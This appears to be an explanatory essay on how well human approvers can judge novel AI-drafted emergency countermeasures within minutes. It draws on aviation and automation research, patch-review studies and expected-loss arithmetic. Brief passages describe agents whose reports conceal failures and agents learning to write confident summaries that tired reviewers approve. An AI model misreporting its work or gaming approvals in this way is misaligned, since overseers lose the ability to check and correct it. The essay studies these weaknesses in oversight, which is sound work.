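# Human approval of novel AI-drafted countermeasures within minutes

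## The approver's task: judging an unfamiliar machine-drafted response in minutes

In an emergency caused by an attack or a failure, an AI system (the drafter) works out a countermeasure, and a person (the approver) decides whether it may run. A countermeasure is any action meant to stop or contain the emergency. It is novel if the drafter composed it during the emergency, and a playbook response if somebody wrote and tested it beforehand. The approver must decide within the approval window, which opens with the request for consent and closes when acting would come too late. No published experiment has tested how people judge novel AI-drafted countermeasures within minutes during an emergency, so the evidence comes from similar situations.

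### An invented example

In this invented case, malware is spreading shortly after 2 a.m. through a regional power grid's controllers, the small industrial computers that open and close circuit breakers in substations. The utility's AI system detects the spread and drafts two countermeasures that nobody at the utility has seen before: a filter rule that drops every network message of the type the malware uses to copy itself, and an isolation plan that cuts fourteen substations off from the control network and leaves them running on local settings. A verifier, a program that checks countermeasures by proof, simulation or tests, runs both against a specification of requirements (such as no overloaded lines and no hospital losing power) and assumptions, and returns a pass. The night operator gets a half-page summary with the word "passed" at the top and a button to approve them. The AI system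 estimates that the malware will reach the main transmission lines in eight minutes.

Suppose also that the filter rule has a fault. The message type that carries the malware also carries the signal that disconnects two large factories when supply runs short, perhaps twice a year. Nobody put that signal into the specification, so the simulation never tested it. This is a silent defect, meaning a fault that passes every automatic check the approver sees.

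The operator has five questions to answer. The first is whether the threat is real. In network logs, a botched software update can look much like malware copying itself between machines, and the operator mostly has the drafter's account of the logs. The second is whether the plan will stop the threat. It can work only if the drafter has correctly identified how the malware spreads; if it also spreads through maintenance laptops, the filter won't block that route. The third is what else the plan will break. The operator can't be sure of having checked everything, because some harms, such as the lost factory signal, may not be listed. The fourth is whether someone can undo the plan. Deleting a filter rule takes seconds, but reconnecting fourteen substations may mean sending crews out by road. The fifth is whether waiting would be worse than approving the plan.

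In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), a study of how air traffic controllers might supervise aircraft that choose their own routes, Dekker and Woods noted that most theories of supervision treat intervention as a trade-off between gathering evidence and acting in time. More evidence improves the assessment, but the problem may meanwhile grow until intervention is hard or impossible. They cite a 1976 report on newly automated steelworks, where supervisors were unsure how a manual action would interfere with the machine's own corrections and frequently left problems to escalate.

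The answers depend on one another. If the operator can easily reverse a step, fairly weak evidence on the other points may be enough. That is a reason to approve the filter at once and hold the isolation plan for a few more minutes, if the screen lets the operator approve them separately. Five questions in eight minutes leaves about a minute and a half for each, before subtracting the time it takes to read the summary.

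### Why a playbook response is easier to approve

Now suppose the utility has a playbook for intrusions that calls for disconnecting all outside vendors and running the substations by hand. Staff practise it every spring. An approver who gets a request to start it mainly has to decide whether the current incident is the kind the playbook is for. Engineers worked out what the playbook breaks and how to reverse it months ago, when they had time to argue about it.

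With a novel countermeasure, all of that work moves into the approval window. Nobody has run the plan before, so it has no track record. The approver's training does not cover it, and the approver has no memory of a similar incident that went well or badly.

Aviation research gives some idea of how this affects people. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reviewed research on pilots of highly automated transport aircraft and reported that most breakdowns between crew and machine occur when workload is high, time is short and the situation is unfamiliar. The night operator faces all three conditions. Olson also reported that people under time pressure consider less of the available information or consider it less carefully, give extra weight to whatever source seems most important, and fixate on one strategy. In the example, the source that seems most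 important is very likely the word "passed".

Olson also describes knowledge that a person has but cannot recall when it is needed. Pilots who had learned to program a holding pattern sometimes could not remember how in flight, and the problem is most common with actions they seldom perform. So the night operator may have learned about the factory signal and still not think of it. Familiarity with the machine does not prevent such lapses either. Before the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a crew under time pressure entered the wrong navigation point into a type of flight computer they used routinely, and took almost a minute to realise that the aircraft was heading in nearly the opposite direction.

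It is uncertain how far these findings apply to approvers. Pilots know their equipment, so the cockpit research may understate the difficulty of judging a plan nobody has seen before. But it may also overstate the difficulty, because pilots have to fly the aircraft at the same time, while an approver may have nothing to do but read.

Novelty also comes in degrees. The operator has probably approved dozens of filter rules, but never this rule together with this isolation plan on a network in its current condition. The familiar parts help the approver assess the plan, but they can also make a strange plan look routine. A playbook has its own weakness, since it may have been thoroughly tested against a different attack.

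### Consent, exception and lapses of attention

In the example, the plan runs only if the operator agrees. This is management by consent, and so is an AI coding agent that asks before it deletes a file. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person objects. The same screen would show a countdown and a stop button, and the isolation would begin when the countdown ended unless the operator stopped it. Dekker and Woods reprint a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan on which the two are adjacent. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves, and at level 6 the supervisor has a limited time to veto it before the machine goes ahead. If the operator is too overwhelmed to respond, the malware keeps running under management by consent, whereas management by exception allows a plan the operator hasn't read to take effect on the grid.

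Neither arrangement ensures that the person checks the response. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, an operator may read "passed" and never open the network logs. Complacency is lax monitoring of a machine that has worked well so far. After two hundred good filter rules from the same drafter, the operator skims the next one. Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention to warnings or requests that are frequent and mostly harmless, as when a nurse on a ward full of beeping monitors stops noticing one that signals real trouble.

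*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, a problem similar to alarm fatigue in which people who use AI agents click through one permission request after another and gradually stop reading them. It is a position paper that draws its evidence from other people's studies. It also lists anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The night operator sees the plan first, and eight minutes leaves little time to form a judgment before reading it.

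Alarm fatigue develops after repeated requests and complacency after a system has performed well, but automation bias can appear the first time someone uses a system. An operator may well trust a novel countermeasure because the AI that drafted it has done well on routine work, even though the countermeasure has no track record and is nothing like that work.

An approver's usefulness depends on the catch rate, which is the share of bad countermeasures they reject, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of good ones they reject. Both matter because an approver who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but never stops any malware. Approval is a rubber stamp when the approver accepts bad countermeasures about as often as good ones. An organisation can't detect this from the signature, but it can test for it by planting seeded faults, which are deliberately bad proposals mixed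 in with the real ones, and counting how many the approver rejects.

### A present-day relative: AI-written security patches

Programmers already do something similar when they review AI-written security patches, which are code changes that close flaws an attacker could use. An AI system writes a fix nobody has seen before, the fix passes the automatic tests, and a person decides whether to add it to the program. But usually no attack is under way, and a reviewer who feels unsure can put off the decision for a few days.

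DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Systems from seven teams hunted for planted flaws in real open-source software and wrote patches for them. The systems ran for around 143 hours with no human intervention, according to *SoK*, a study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* give the average for the 2024 semifinal as two hours. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. (DARPA first gave the total as 70 and then corrected it, so older accounts have lower percentages.) The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, with 11 patches, while Zhang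 and colleagues counted 25, with 12 patched. People judged these findings afterwards, when they went to the maintainers, the programmers who look after each project.

Drafting can now be much quicker. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta, which won the final, describes coding agents as producing patches "often in seconds". In early 2026 the team ran ten combinations of coding agent and model on the contest's 63 planted flaws, then reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The review took so much work that the team ran each combination only once. With the best combination, about a fifth of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Even with no time limit, the reviewers could not agree on whether four of the patches were right.

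Stronger models have come out since, so that share may have fallen. But in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two later models on six recent flaws in mid-2026 and got few complete fixes. They deliberately chose complex flaws, and AI models did most of the grading. They recommend keeping engineers who know the code in charge of the process.

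Google uses human review with CodeMender, its patch-writing agent. In October 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) had human researchers review every patch before sending it to an outside project. On 29 July 2026 Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced that CodeMender would now write patches for flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that tests open-source programs for crashes. Google's own engineers review each patch before the maintainer decides whether to accept it. Google calls its engineers' review a temporary measure for the beta phase and gives no figure for how fast the patches come.

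A proper reading can take half an hour or more. In their test of two patch-writing agents, Zhang and colleagues spent two person-weeks checking by hand the patches that had passed the automatic checks. These covered 110 pairings of an agent with a flaw, so at forty hours a week each pairing took about 45 minutes. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A Taiwanese news report on the pilot, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), adds that seven researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. It also quotes a maintainer of the image program ImageMagick, who used to need between half an hour and an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix.

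Working through a whole queue of flaws takes even longer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's use of AI to find flaws in important software, identifies human capacity to triage, report and patch them as the bottleneck. As of May, a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 fixed flaws after seven months. These figures include the time busy volunteers spend designing fixes, so they are a poor guide to what one person could do in eight minutes of full attention.

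One experiment comes nearer to that pace. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, gave 111 Master's students and 14 professionals at most 75 minutes to study four real flaws with two AI-written patches for each, or a little over nine minutes a patch, questionnaire included. Participants knew that every patch compiled and passed its tests. They favoured patches that made clear how the flaw was fixed, kept the program's existing behaviour and looked easy to install. Some switched their choice when the experimenters told them, falsely, that a human had written the other patch, although most ignored this information. The experiment recorded which patches people preferred and why, but not how often they caught a bad one, so it does not show whether nine minutes is enough to do so.

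### Why people want an approver at all

One reason is accountability. If the isolation plan blacks out a city, the public will want somebody who made the decision and can explain it, and a program cannot resign or stand trial. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Olson describes how responsibility can be separated from authority, as when a pilot answers for the aircraft but cannot take every action that safety calls for. On Olson's account, even if nobody locks the controls, a decision aid also takes authority from the pilot when its workings are too complex for the pilot to tell whether the advice is sound. The night operator is in much the same position, because they are free to refuse the plan and must answer for it, but have only eight minutes to understand it.

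The approver may also have information that the machine lacks. For example, a repair crew may be working on a line that the plan would switch back on, with the paperwork not yet entered in the system. Olson describes a similar problem in the cockpit. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the descent, because the designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction. If the change is only a sidestep to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep those limits. The pilot knows which kind of change it is, but the computer has no way to get that information from the pilot, who often doesn't notice that the limits are gone and so can't correct the error.

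The drafter may also be pursuing the wrong goal. A system built to stop malware as fast as possible may draft a plan that causes a blackout the utility would never choose, and if the specification contains the same mistake, the verifier will pass the plan. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance every way a flexible agent might fail, so someone has to judge its actions while it runs. They also point to agents whose reports conceal failures, which is a problem for an approver who has little besides the drafter's summary to go on.

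These reasons require very different amounts of scrutiny. Signing a form takes a second and gives the public someone to blame, whether or not the signer understood the plan. Spotting the repair crew takes perhaps half a minute, provided the summary lists the lines that will go live. The operator then has the rest of the eight minutes to judge whether the drafter is pursuing the right goal or has left out the factories, which requires comparing the plan with purposes that nobody wrote down.

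## Theory: what a short human review can add

The night operator in the power-grid example will approve some bad countermeasures and reject some good ones. The value of this review depends on three quantities: the chance *p* that a draft is bad when it reaches the operator, the catch rate *d* (the share of bad drafts the operator rejects) and the false rejection rate *f* (the share of good drafts the operator rejects).

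### How far an approval lowers the risk

Suppose 10,000 drafts reach an approver and 5% of them, 500, are bad. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the approver rejects 68 of the bad drafts and approves the other 432. With a false rejection rate of 3%, the approver also rejects 285 of the 9,500 good drafts and approves 9,215. That makes 9,647 approved drafts, of which 432 are bad, or about 4.5%. In symbols, the chance that an approved draft is bad is

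p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The top line counts the bad drafts that get through, and the bottom line counts all the drafts that get through.

The 5% is invented. The 13.6% comes from a test, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), of whether people notice a dangerous command among a coding agent's permission requests. The 3% is the rejection rate for such requests in ordinary use, so it only approximates *f*. A stronger reviewer, also invented, who catches 60% of bad drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones would reduce the risk to about 2.3%.

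Before the review, the odds that a draft is bad are 1 to 19. An approval multiplies those odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.89 for the weak reviewer and 0.44 for the strong one. This ratio is close to 1 for a reviewer who rubber-stamps drafts, and exactly 1 for one who approves everything or decides by tossing a coin.

The weak reviewer could catch more bad drafts by being more suspicious, but still not as many as the strong reviewer. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a person's ability to tell good cases from bad ones (sensitivity) from the amount of evidence they demand before deciding (the threshold). In its standard form, with normal curves of equal width, a weak reviewer suspicious enough to reject 10% of good drafts would catch about 31% of bad ones. The strong reviewer catches 60% while rejecting the same share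 of good drafts, so most of the difference between them is sensitivity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to people who check an AI system's recommendations, and argues that a recommendation can shift the threshold itself. An operator who sees "passed" may demand less evidence even if they can read logs as well as before.

### Run, hold or ask

A review that lowers risk is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Sheridan and Parasuraman (*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, 2000) proposed using expected value to settle such questions, based on the miss and false-alarm rates of the person and the machine, the prior probability of a failure, and the consequences of each kind of error. The same method can compare running a drafted countermeasure automatically, holding it automatically, and asking a person.

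Suppose the loss is 100 when a bad plan runs, 20 when any plan is rejected (because the attack continues) and zero when a good plan runs. One in twenty drafts is bad, so the average loss is 5 if every draft runs and 20 if every draft is rejected. With the weak reviewer, the average loss is 5.03 per draft, with 4.32 from bad plans that are approved and 0.71 from rejections. With the strong reviewer, it is 4.5, with 2.0 from bad plans and 2.5 from rejections. On these figures, running every draft without review is slightly better than using the weak reviewer, before counting any loss from delay.

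This is because good drafts outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1. Rejecting a bad plan reduces the loss by 80, from 100 to 20, while rejecting a good one adds a loss of 20. The review therefore helps only if 80*d* is greater than 19 × 20*f*, or 380*f*, so the catch rate *d* must be more than 4.75 times the false rejection rate *f*. The ratio is 6 for the strong reviewer but only 4.5 for the weak one. Being more suspicious makes the weak reviewer's result worse, at about 5.7.

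The order of the policies depends heavily on the costs:

| Cost of a bad plan that runs / of a rejected plan | Run automatically | Hold automatically | Ask the weak reviewer | Ask the strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 20 | 5 | 20 | 5.03 | 4.5 |
| 500 / 20 | 25 | 20 | 22.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 / 20 | 50 | 20 | 43.9 | 22.5 |
| 100 / 60 | 5 | 60 | 6.4 | 9.5 |

When a bad plan causes a loss of 500, the strong reviewer is easily the best choice. At 1,000, even the strong reviewer approves too many bad plans, and holding every plan loses less. In the last row, a rejection causes a loss of 60, perhaps because nothing else would stop the malware. The strong reviewer rejects more good plans than the weak one and so does worse in that row.

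Delay can also make a strong reviewer worse than running drafts automatically. With the original figures, the reviewer's advantage is only 0.5 per draft. If each minute of waiting adds 0.1 to the damage, five minutes of reading cancels that advantage, and the night operator has eight minutes to read.

### When the clock runs out

An approval system also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. Suppose the strong reviewer sometimes misses the approval window, and the system then holds the plan. The loss is 20 for each missed request and 4.5 for each answered one, so the policy is no better than running everything once about 3% of requests go unanswered. If the system runs unanswered plans instead, the average loss stays below 5 however often the reviewer is late.

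If nobody has reviewed a plan, running it has a lower expected loss than holding it when *p* is below the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from a bad plan. That cutoff is 20% at the original values and drops to 2% if the loss from a bad plan is 1,000, so no single default can be right for every countermeasure.

Rules for AI agents mostly favour holding. Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling what agents do, recommends denial when an approval request times out. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines harnesses, the software that carries out an AI model's actions, and compares denying after a timeout, waiting without limit, and waiting with one reminder. Four of the five harnesses tested wait without limit. This makes sense for everyday coding, where an unanswered request usually does little more than stall a task.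 In an emergency, though, waiting without limit has the same effect as holding the plan, because the malware keeps spreading while the request goes unanswered.

There are also good reasons to distrust a rule that runs unanswered plans, even where the arithmetic favours it. An attacker who knows the rule can try to keep the approver busy until the window closes. Plans that run out of time also differ from the average draft. They may be longer and more confusing, and could well be bad more often, so the calculation should use the *p* for plans that people fail to finish reading.

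Setting the default separately for each step avoids some of this. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about automated industrial plants, recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and inexpensive. For failures that unfold within seconds, it called a reliable automatic response necessary, and said that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable. With slower failures, well-practised manual responses may give operators more time. In the grid example, the filter rule is easy to undo, so letting it run at the end of the window risks little as long as somebody looks at it soon afterwards. For the isolation plan, holding is the safer default unless the malware would do still more damage in the meantime.

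### What a verifier leaves for the person

A verifier that runs before the human review lowers *p*, but it also changes which faults the approver sees. If 200 of 1,000 drafts are bad, and the verifier rejects 160 of those and no good ones, the approver receives 840 drafts, of which 40 (4.8%) are bad, all with silent defects.

Suppose the approver would catch 90% of the faults that the verifier also catches, but only 15% of the silent ones. This person would catch 75% of the original 200 bad drafts. An organisation that relied on that figure would expect 10 bad drafts to get past both checks. In fact, the approver would catch only 6 of the 40 that the verifier passes, and 34 would get through. *d* is therefore useful only if it is measured on faults that the verifier passes, and audits should seed faults of that kind.

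A better verifier also makes it harder for the human review to be worthwhile. With the original losses, if only 1% of drafts reaching the approver are bad, the catch rate must be about 25 times the false rejection rate, and even the strong reviewer falls far short. If *p* is 20%, the two rates need only be equal. Running and holding then each give a loss of 20, which the weak reviewer reduces to 18.3 and the strong one to 12. It is unknown which case applies to novel countermeasures, but 20% is close to the share of wrong patches that got past every check in Team Atlanta's trial.

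### When the person and the machine miss the same fault

If a verifier misses 10% of faults and a person misses 20%, the share that gets past both is 2% only if their errors are independent. Otherwise, the chance that both miss a fault is the product of the two rates plus their *covariance*, which is positive when the faults that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) worked through such a case for breast X-rays, where software marks suspicious areas and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. They used illustrative numbers whose sizes they describe as realistic. Nine in ten cancers are easy to see. The software misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. The reader misses 40% of the difficult cancers that the software has marked and 90%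 of those it hasn't.

On these figures, the software misses 10.4% of cancers and the reader misses 18.9%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 2.0% of cancers, but they both miss 4.8%. Improving the software lowers the reader's miss rate surprisingly little. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases by 90% lowers the reader's rate from 18.9% to 18.7%, and doing the same for difficult cases instead lowers it to 17.1%. Even perfect software would leave it at 16.6%, because readers also miss cancers that the software has marked.

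Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same mathematics to AI systems that write, defend and test software. If the drafter and the checker come from similar models or learned from similar data, the checker tends to accept the mistakes that the drafter tends to make. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that, in the limit, two closely correlated checkers together miss about as much as either would alone. A proof or a deterministic test can remove this correlation, but only for the kinds of fault it covers, which don't include errors in the specification.

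People can share the machine's errors too. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ghanem adds that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. The night operator reads the drafter's account and then the verifier's pass, and neither mentions the factory signal. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how people count overlapping evidence twice by treating agreement between sources as independent confirmation.

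How much human and machine errors overlap in practice seems to vary by task. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 lay people and four AI models to distinguish real from AI-made photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence. The models' errors were strongly correlated with each other but largely uncorrelated with the people's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), however, cites evidence that in breast screening, the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

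Independence is also worth little without skill. On images from the two strongest generators, Tan and colleagues' participants were correct about half the time, no better than guessing. Coin flips are also independent of the verifier, but they would not protect the grid.

Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing a checker's miss rate on the drafter's own faults by its miss rate on faults that somebody else planted. If the checker's errors are independent of the drafter's, the ratio is 1. If an approver misses 40% of planted faults but 80% of the drafter's, the ratio is 2, and an audit that used only planted faults would put the catch rate at 60% when the rate for the drafter's own faults is 20%.

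### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

These calculations all treat *d* as fixed for a given approver. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of requests, called the capacity, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, asking about all 125 agent actions let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while asking about 64% of the actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones.

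Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not direct evidence about real people. The penalties are also assumed. Turan set the penalty for letting the worst actions run at fifty times that for a needless question. At that ratio, before allowing for fatigue, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything. A lower ratio could have given a different answer, as it does in the table above.

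The arithmetic also assumes that every plan is either good or bad. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, and the cautious one called 45 safe while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. If people differ as much over a countermeasure, then *p*, *d* and *f* all depend on whose judgement counts as correct. The formulas also leave out anything an approver can do besides say yes or no, such as cutting a plan in half or ringing the factory.

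An average catch rate of 60% might also hide a rate of 90% on harmless slips and almost zero on the fault that blacks out a city. Strigini and colleagues warn against relying on averages for this reason. They add that such models handle small changes better than large ones, because people change how they work when the machine changes. How *d* rises with each extra minute of reading matters most for the night operator, and only measurements of people can establish it, not a model of this kind.

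### Bainbridge's ironies and the wearing down of skill

Bainbridge gave a reason to expect *d* to fall as machines improve. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may no longer be an expert when a fault occurs. Handling a fault also takes more skill than normal operation.

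Time pressure makes this worse. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act quickly without that preparation has only minimal information to act on. The night operator's whole approval window is about half as long as the shortest of those preparation periods.

Bainbridge also questioned whether a person can check the computer at all. A plant has automatic control because the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so nobody can verify its decisions in real time. A person can judge only whether they seem acceptable. And if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should win when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task". Approving countermeasures is a little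 less hopeless than monitoring continuous control, since an approver judges one plan at a time and may know things that the drafter doesn't, such as where the repair crew is. But the argument applies fully to anyone who tries to redo the drafter's analysis in eight minutes.

In 2026 Mitchell and colleagues extended the argument to AI agents, summing it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing that work and start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider. If developers train the next version to win approvals, and tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agent learns to write more of them, which makes the next reviewer's job even harder.

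The evidence for lasting harm is uneven. It includes studies of essay writing and of ordinary office and programming work, which are very different from working in a control room at night. Some critics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, or that better explanations and logs will give them what they need. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. They accept that better tools are part of the solution, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader.

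Practice can probably restore some of the lost skill. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of manual control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator, and Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend regular work without AI help. Novel countermeasures are harder to practise because, as Bainbridge recognised, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Training can still teach general strategies, such as asking what else uses the message type that a filter would block. The drafter's design can also help. Bainbridge argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if they are less efficient. A drafter that built its plans from steps the operators had rehearsed would be less flexible, but the operator could spend most of the eight minutes checking how the steps fit together.

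## Simulator experiments and military exercises: experts judging machine-drafted plans

To measure a real approver's catch rate, researchers have to watch people judge machine-drafted plans, some of them bad. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports one of the most detailed experiments of this kind. Thirty airline pilots used a computer tool for changing an aircraft's route in mid-flight. In one of the four cases, the tool recommended a route that a careful pilot should have rejected.

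### Thirty pilots and three planning tools

Pilots often have to change course because a storm has moved, an airport has closed or a passenger has fallen ill. The volunteers came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each had a map showing current weather, a one-hour forecast, winds and the air routes between navigation points. The computer calculated fuel use and arrival time for any route they drew.

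The experimenters assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of the tool. In the first, pilots sketched every route by clicking from one navigation point to the next. The second also let them set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third had all of these features and also showed a suggested route as soon as a case began. Under the instructions, these pilots could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or make their own.

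| Pilots out of ten who… | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route (reasonable) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: worked out routes in more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: chose a slower southern route | 4 | 1 at most | 0 |
| Case 2: worked out routes in more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's route (poor) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
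| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: chose the northern route, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: worked out routes in more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, through scattered thunderstorms, some of them too tall to fly over. The automatic suggestion was an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it accepted any gap the forecast showed as open. A route further west was better. One of the ten pilots who had only the sketching tool chose the eastern route, compared with three of those who could ask for a suggestion and four of those who got one automatically.

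Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group had worked out routes in more than one direction, so blind trust doesn't explain this. Several of them looked at the suggestion, worked out a western alternative, and saw moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes on its last third. They rejected the western route for that one fault and went back to the eastern one, without asking what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. A log of the screens they opened would still have made them look diligent. One of these pilots said in the debriefing that he would actually prefer to go west.

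### How a finished plan changes what people look at

Case 1 helps explain why pilots with a suggestion thought less about the forecast. A line of storms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went north of it. The ten who sketched had to build the route one leg at a time. At one navigation point, they zoomed in on the map to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north a little longer, and saw how close the turn would take them to the storm. Many then wondered what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted, and six chose a wider detour. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the national map and concluded that it was fine.

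Both routes were reasonable in that case, so the lack of doubt did no harm. Layton and colleagues had not predicted this difference between the groups. They remarked that, as designers, they had failed to consider the uncertainty in the weather, much as the pilots with the automatic suggestion had. The night operator in the grid example is in a similar position to those pilots. The operator sees a finished filter rule and was not there when the drafter chose which message type to block, when somebody might have asked what else uses it.

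Pilots working without suggestions made other mistakes. In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the storm looked smaller on its southern side, but a southern detour ran into headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Four of the sketching pilots went south, and three pilots in that group never opened the wind display. Nobody in the automatic group went south. In Case 3, one sketching pilot flew all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the best-looking next leg at each point and ended up on the poor eastern route without the computer suggesting it.

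Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that keeping people involved is enough to prevent bad plans. They also thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation to help a designer. One of their proposals was to have the computer offer the best route in each general direction, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warned that pilots might then fixate on these routes and miss a better one.

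Case 4 had no agreed answer. The northern route saved about 2% in fuel and three minutes, while the southern route stayed further from a storm near Dallas that was drifting north-east. Ten of the 30 pilots went south. An approver who rejects a plan in a case like this hasn't necessarily made an error.

### A catch rate from ten pilots

Six of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion rejected the poor route in Case 3, a catch rate of 60%. This happens to match the rate assumed for the hypothetical strong reviewer in the earlier arithmetic, but with only ten pilots, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

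The false rejection rate depends on whether Case 4 is included. In Cases 1 and 2, pilots in the automatic group went against a reasonable suggestion in one of 20 decisions, or 5%. Including the three pilots who didn't go north in Case 4 raises the rate to 4 in 30, or about 13%. The catch rate is 12 times the false rejection rate without Case 4 but only 4.5 times with it, and the review in the earlier example needed a ratio of at least 4.75 to be worthwhile. These pilots also had an advantage over the night operator, since they lost little by rejecting the computer's route when they could fly another one.

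The difference between the tools is even less certain than the catch rate. A NASA report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues), states that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but that was four pilots instead of one. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten. The results for Cases 1 and 2 are statistically firmer, and the pilots' remarks while they worked give a plausible reason for the difference in Case 3. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, to find out when computer suggestions help them and when they do harm.

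The pilots were not in a great hurry either. The session lasted three hours and training took up about half of it, which left up to 22 minutes for each case. Layton and colleagues describe no countdown. An approver with eight minutes could do worse, or could do the same thing faster, since most of the pilots who went wrong in Case 3 had time to ask a question but didn't think of one.

### When the machine does more than the approver expects

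Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, added time pressure. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in a simulator while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). The aircraft's automated systems could carry out a clearance if the pilot agreed. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilots needed to notice before agreeing.

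The conflicts were of two kinds, both defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is faulty. The instruction may break another rule of the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound, but the machine carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want, by doing less, more or something different.

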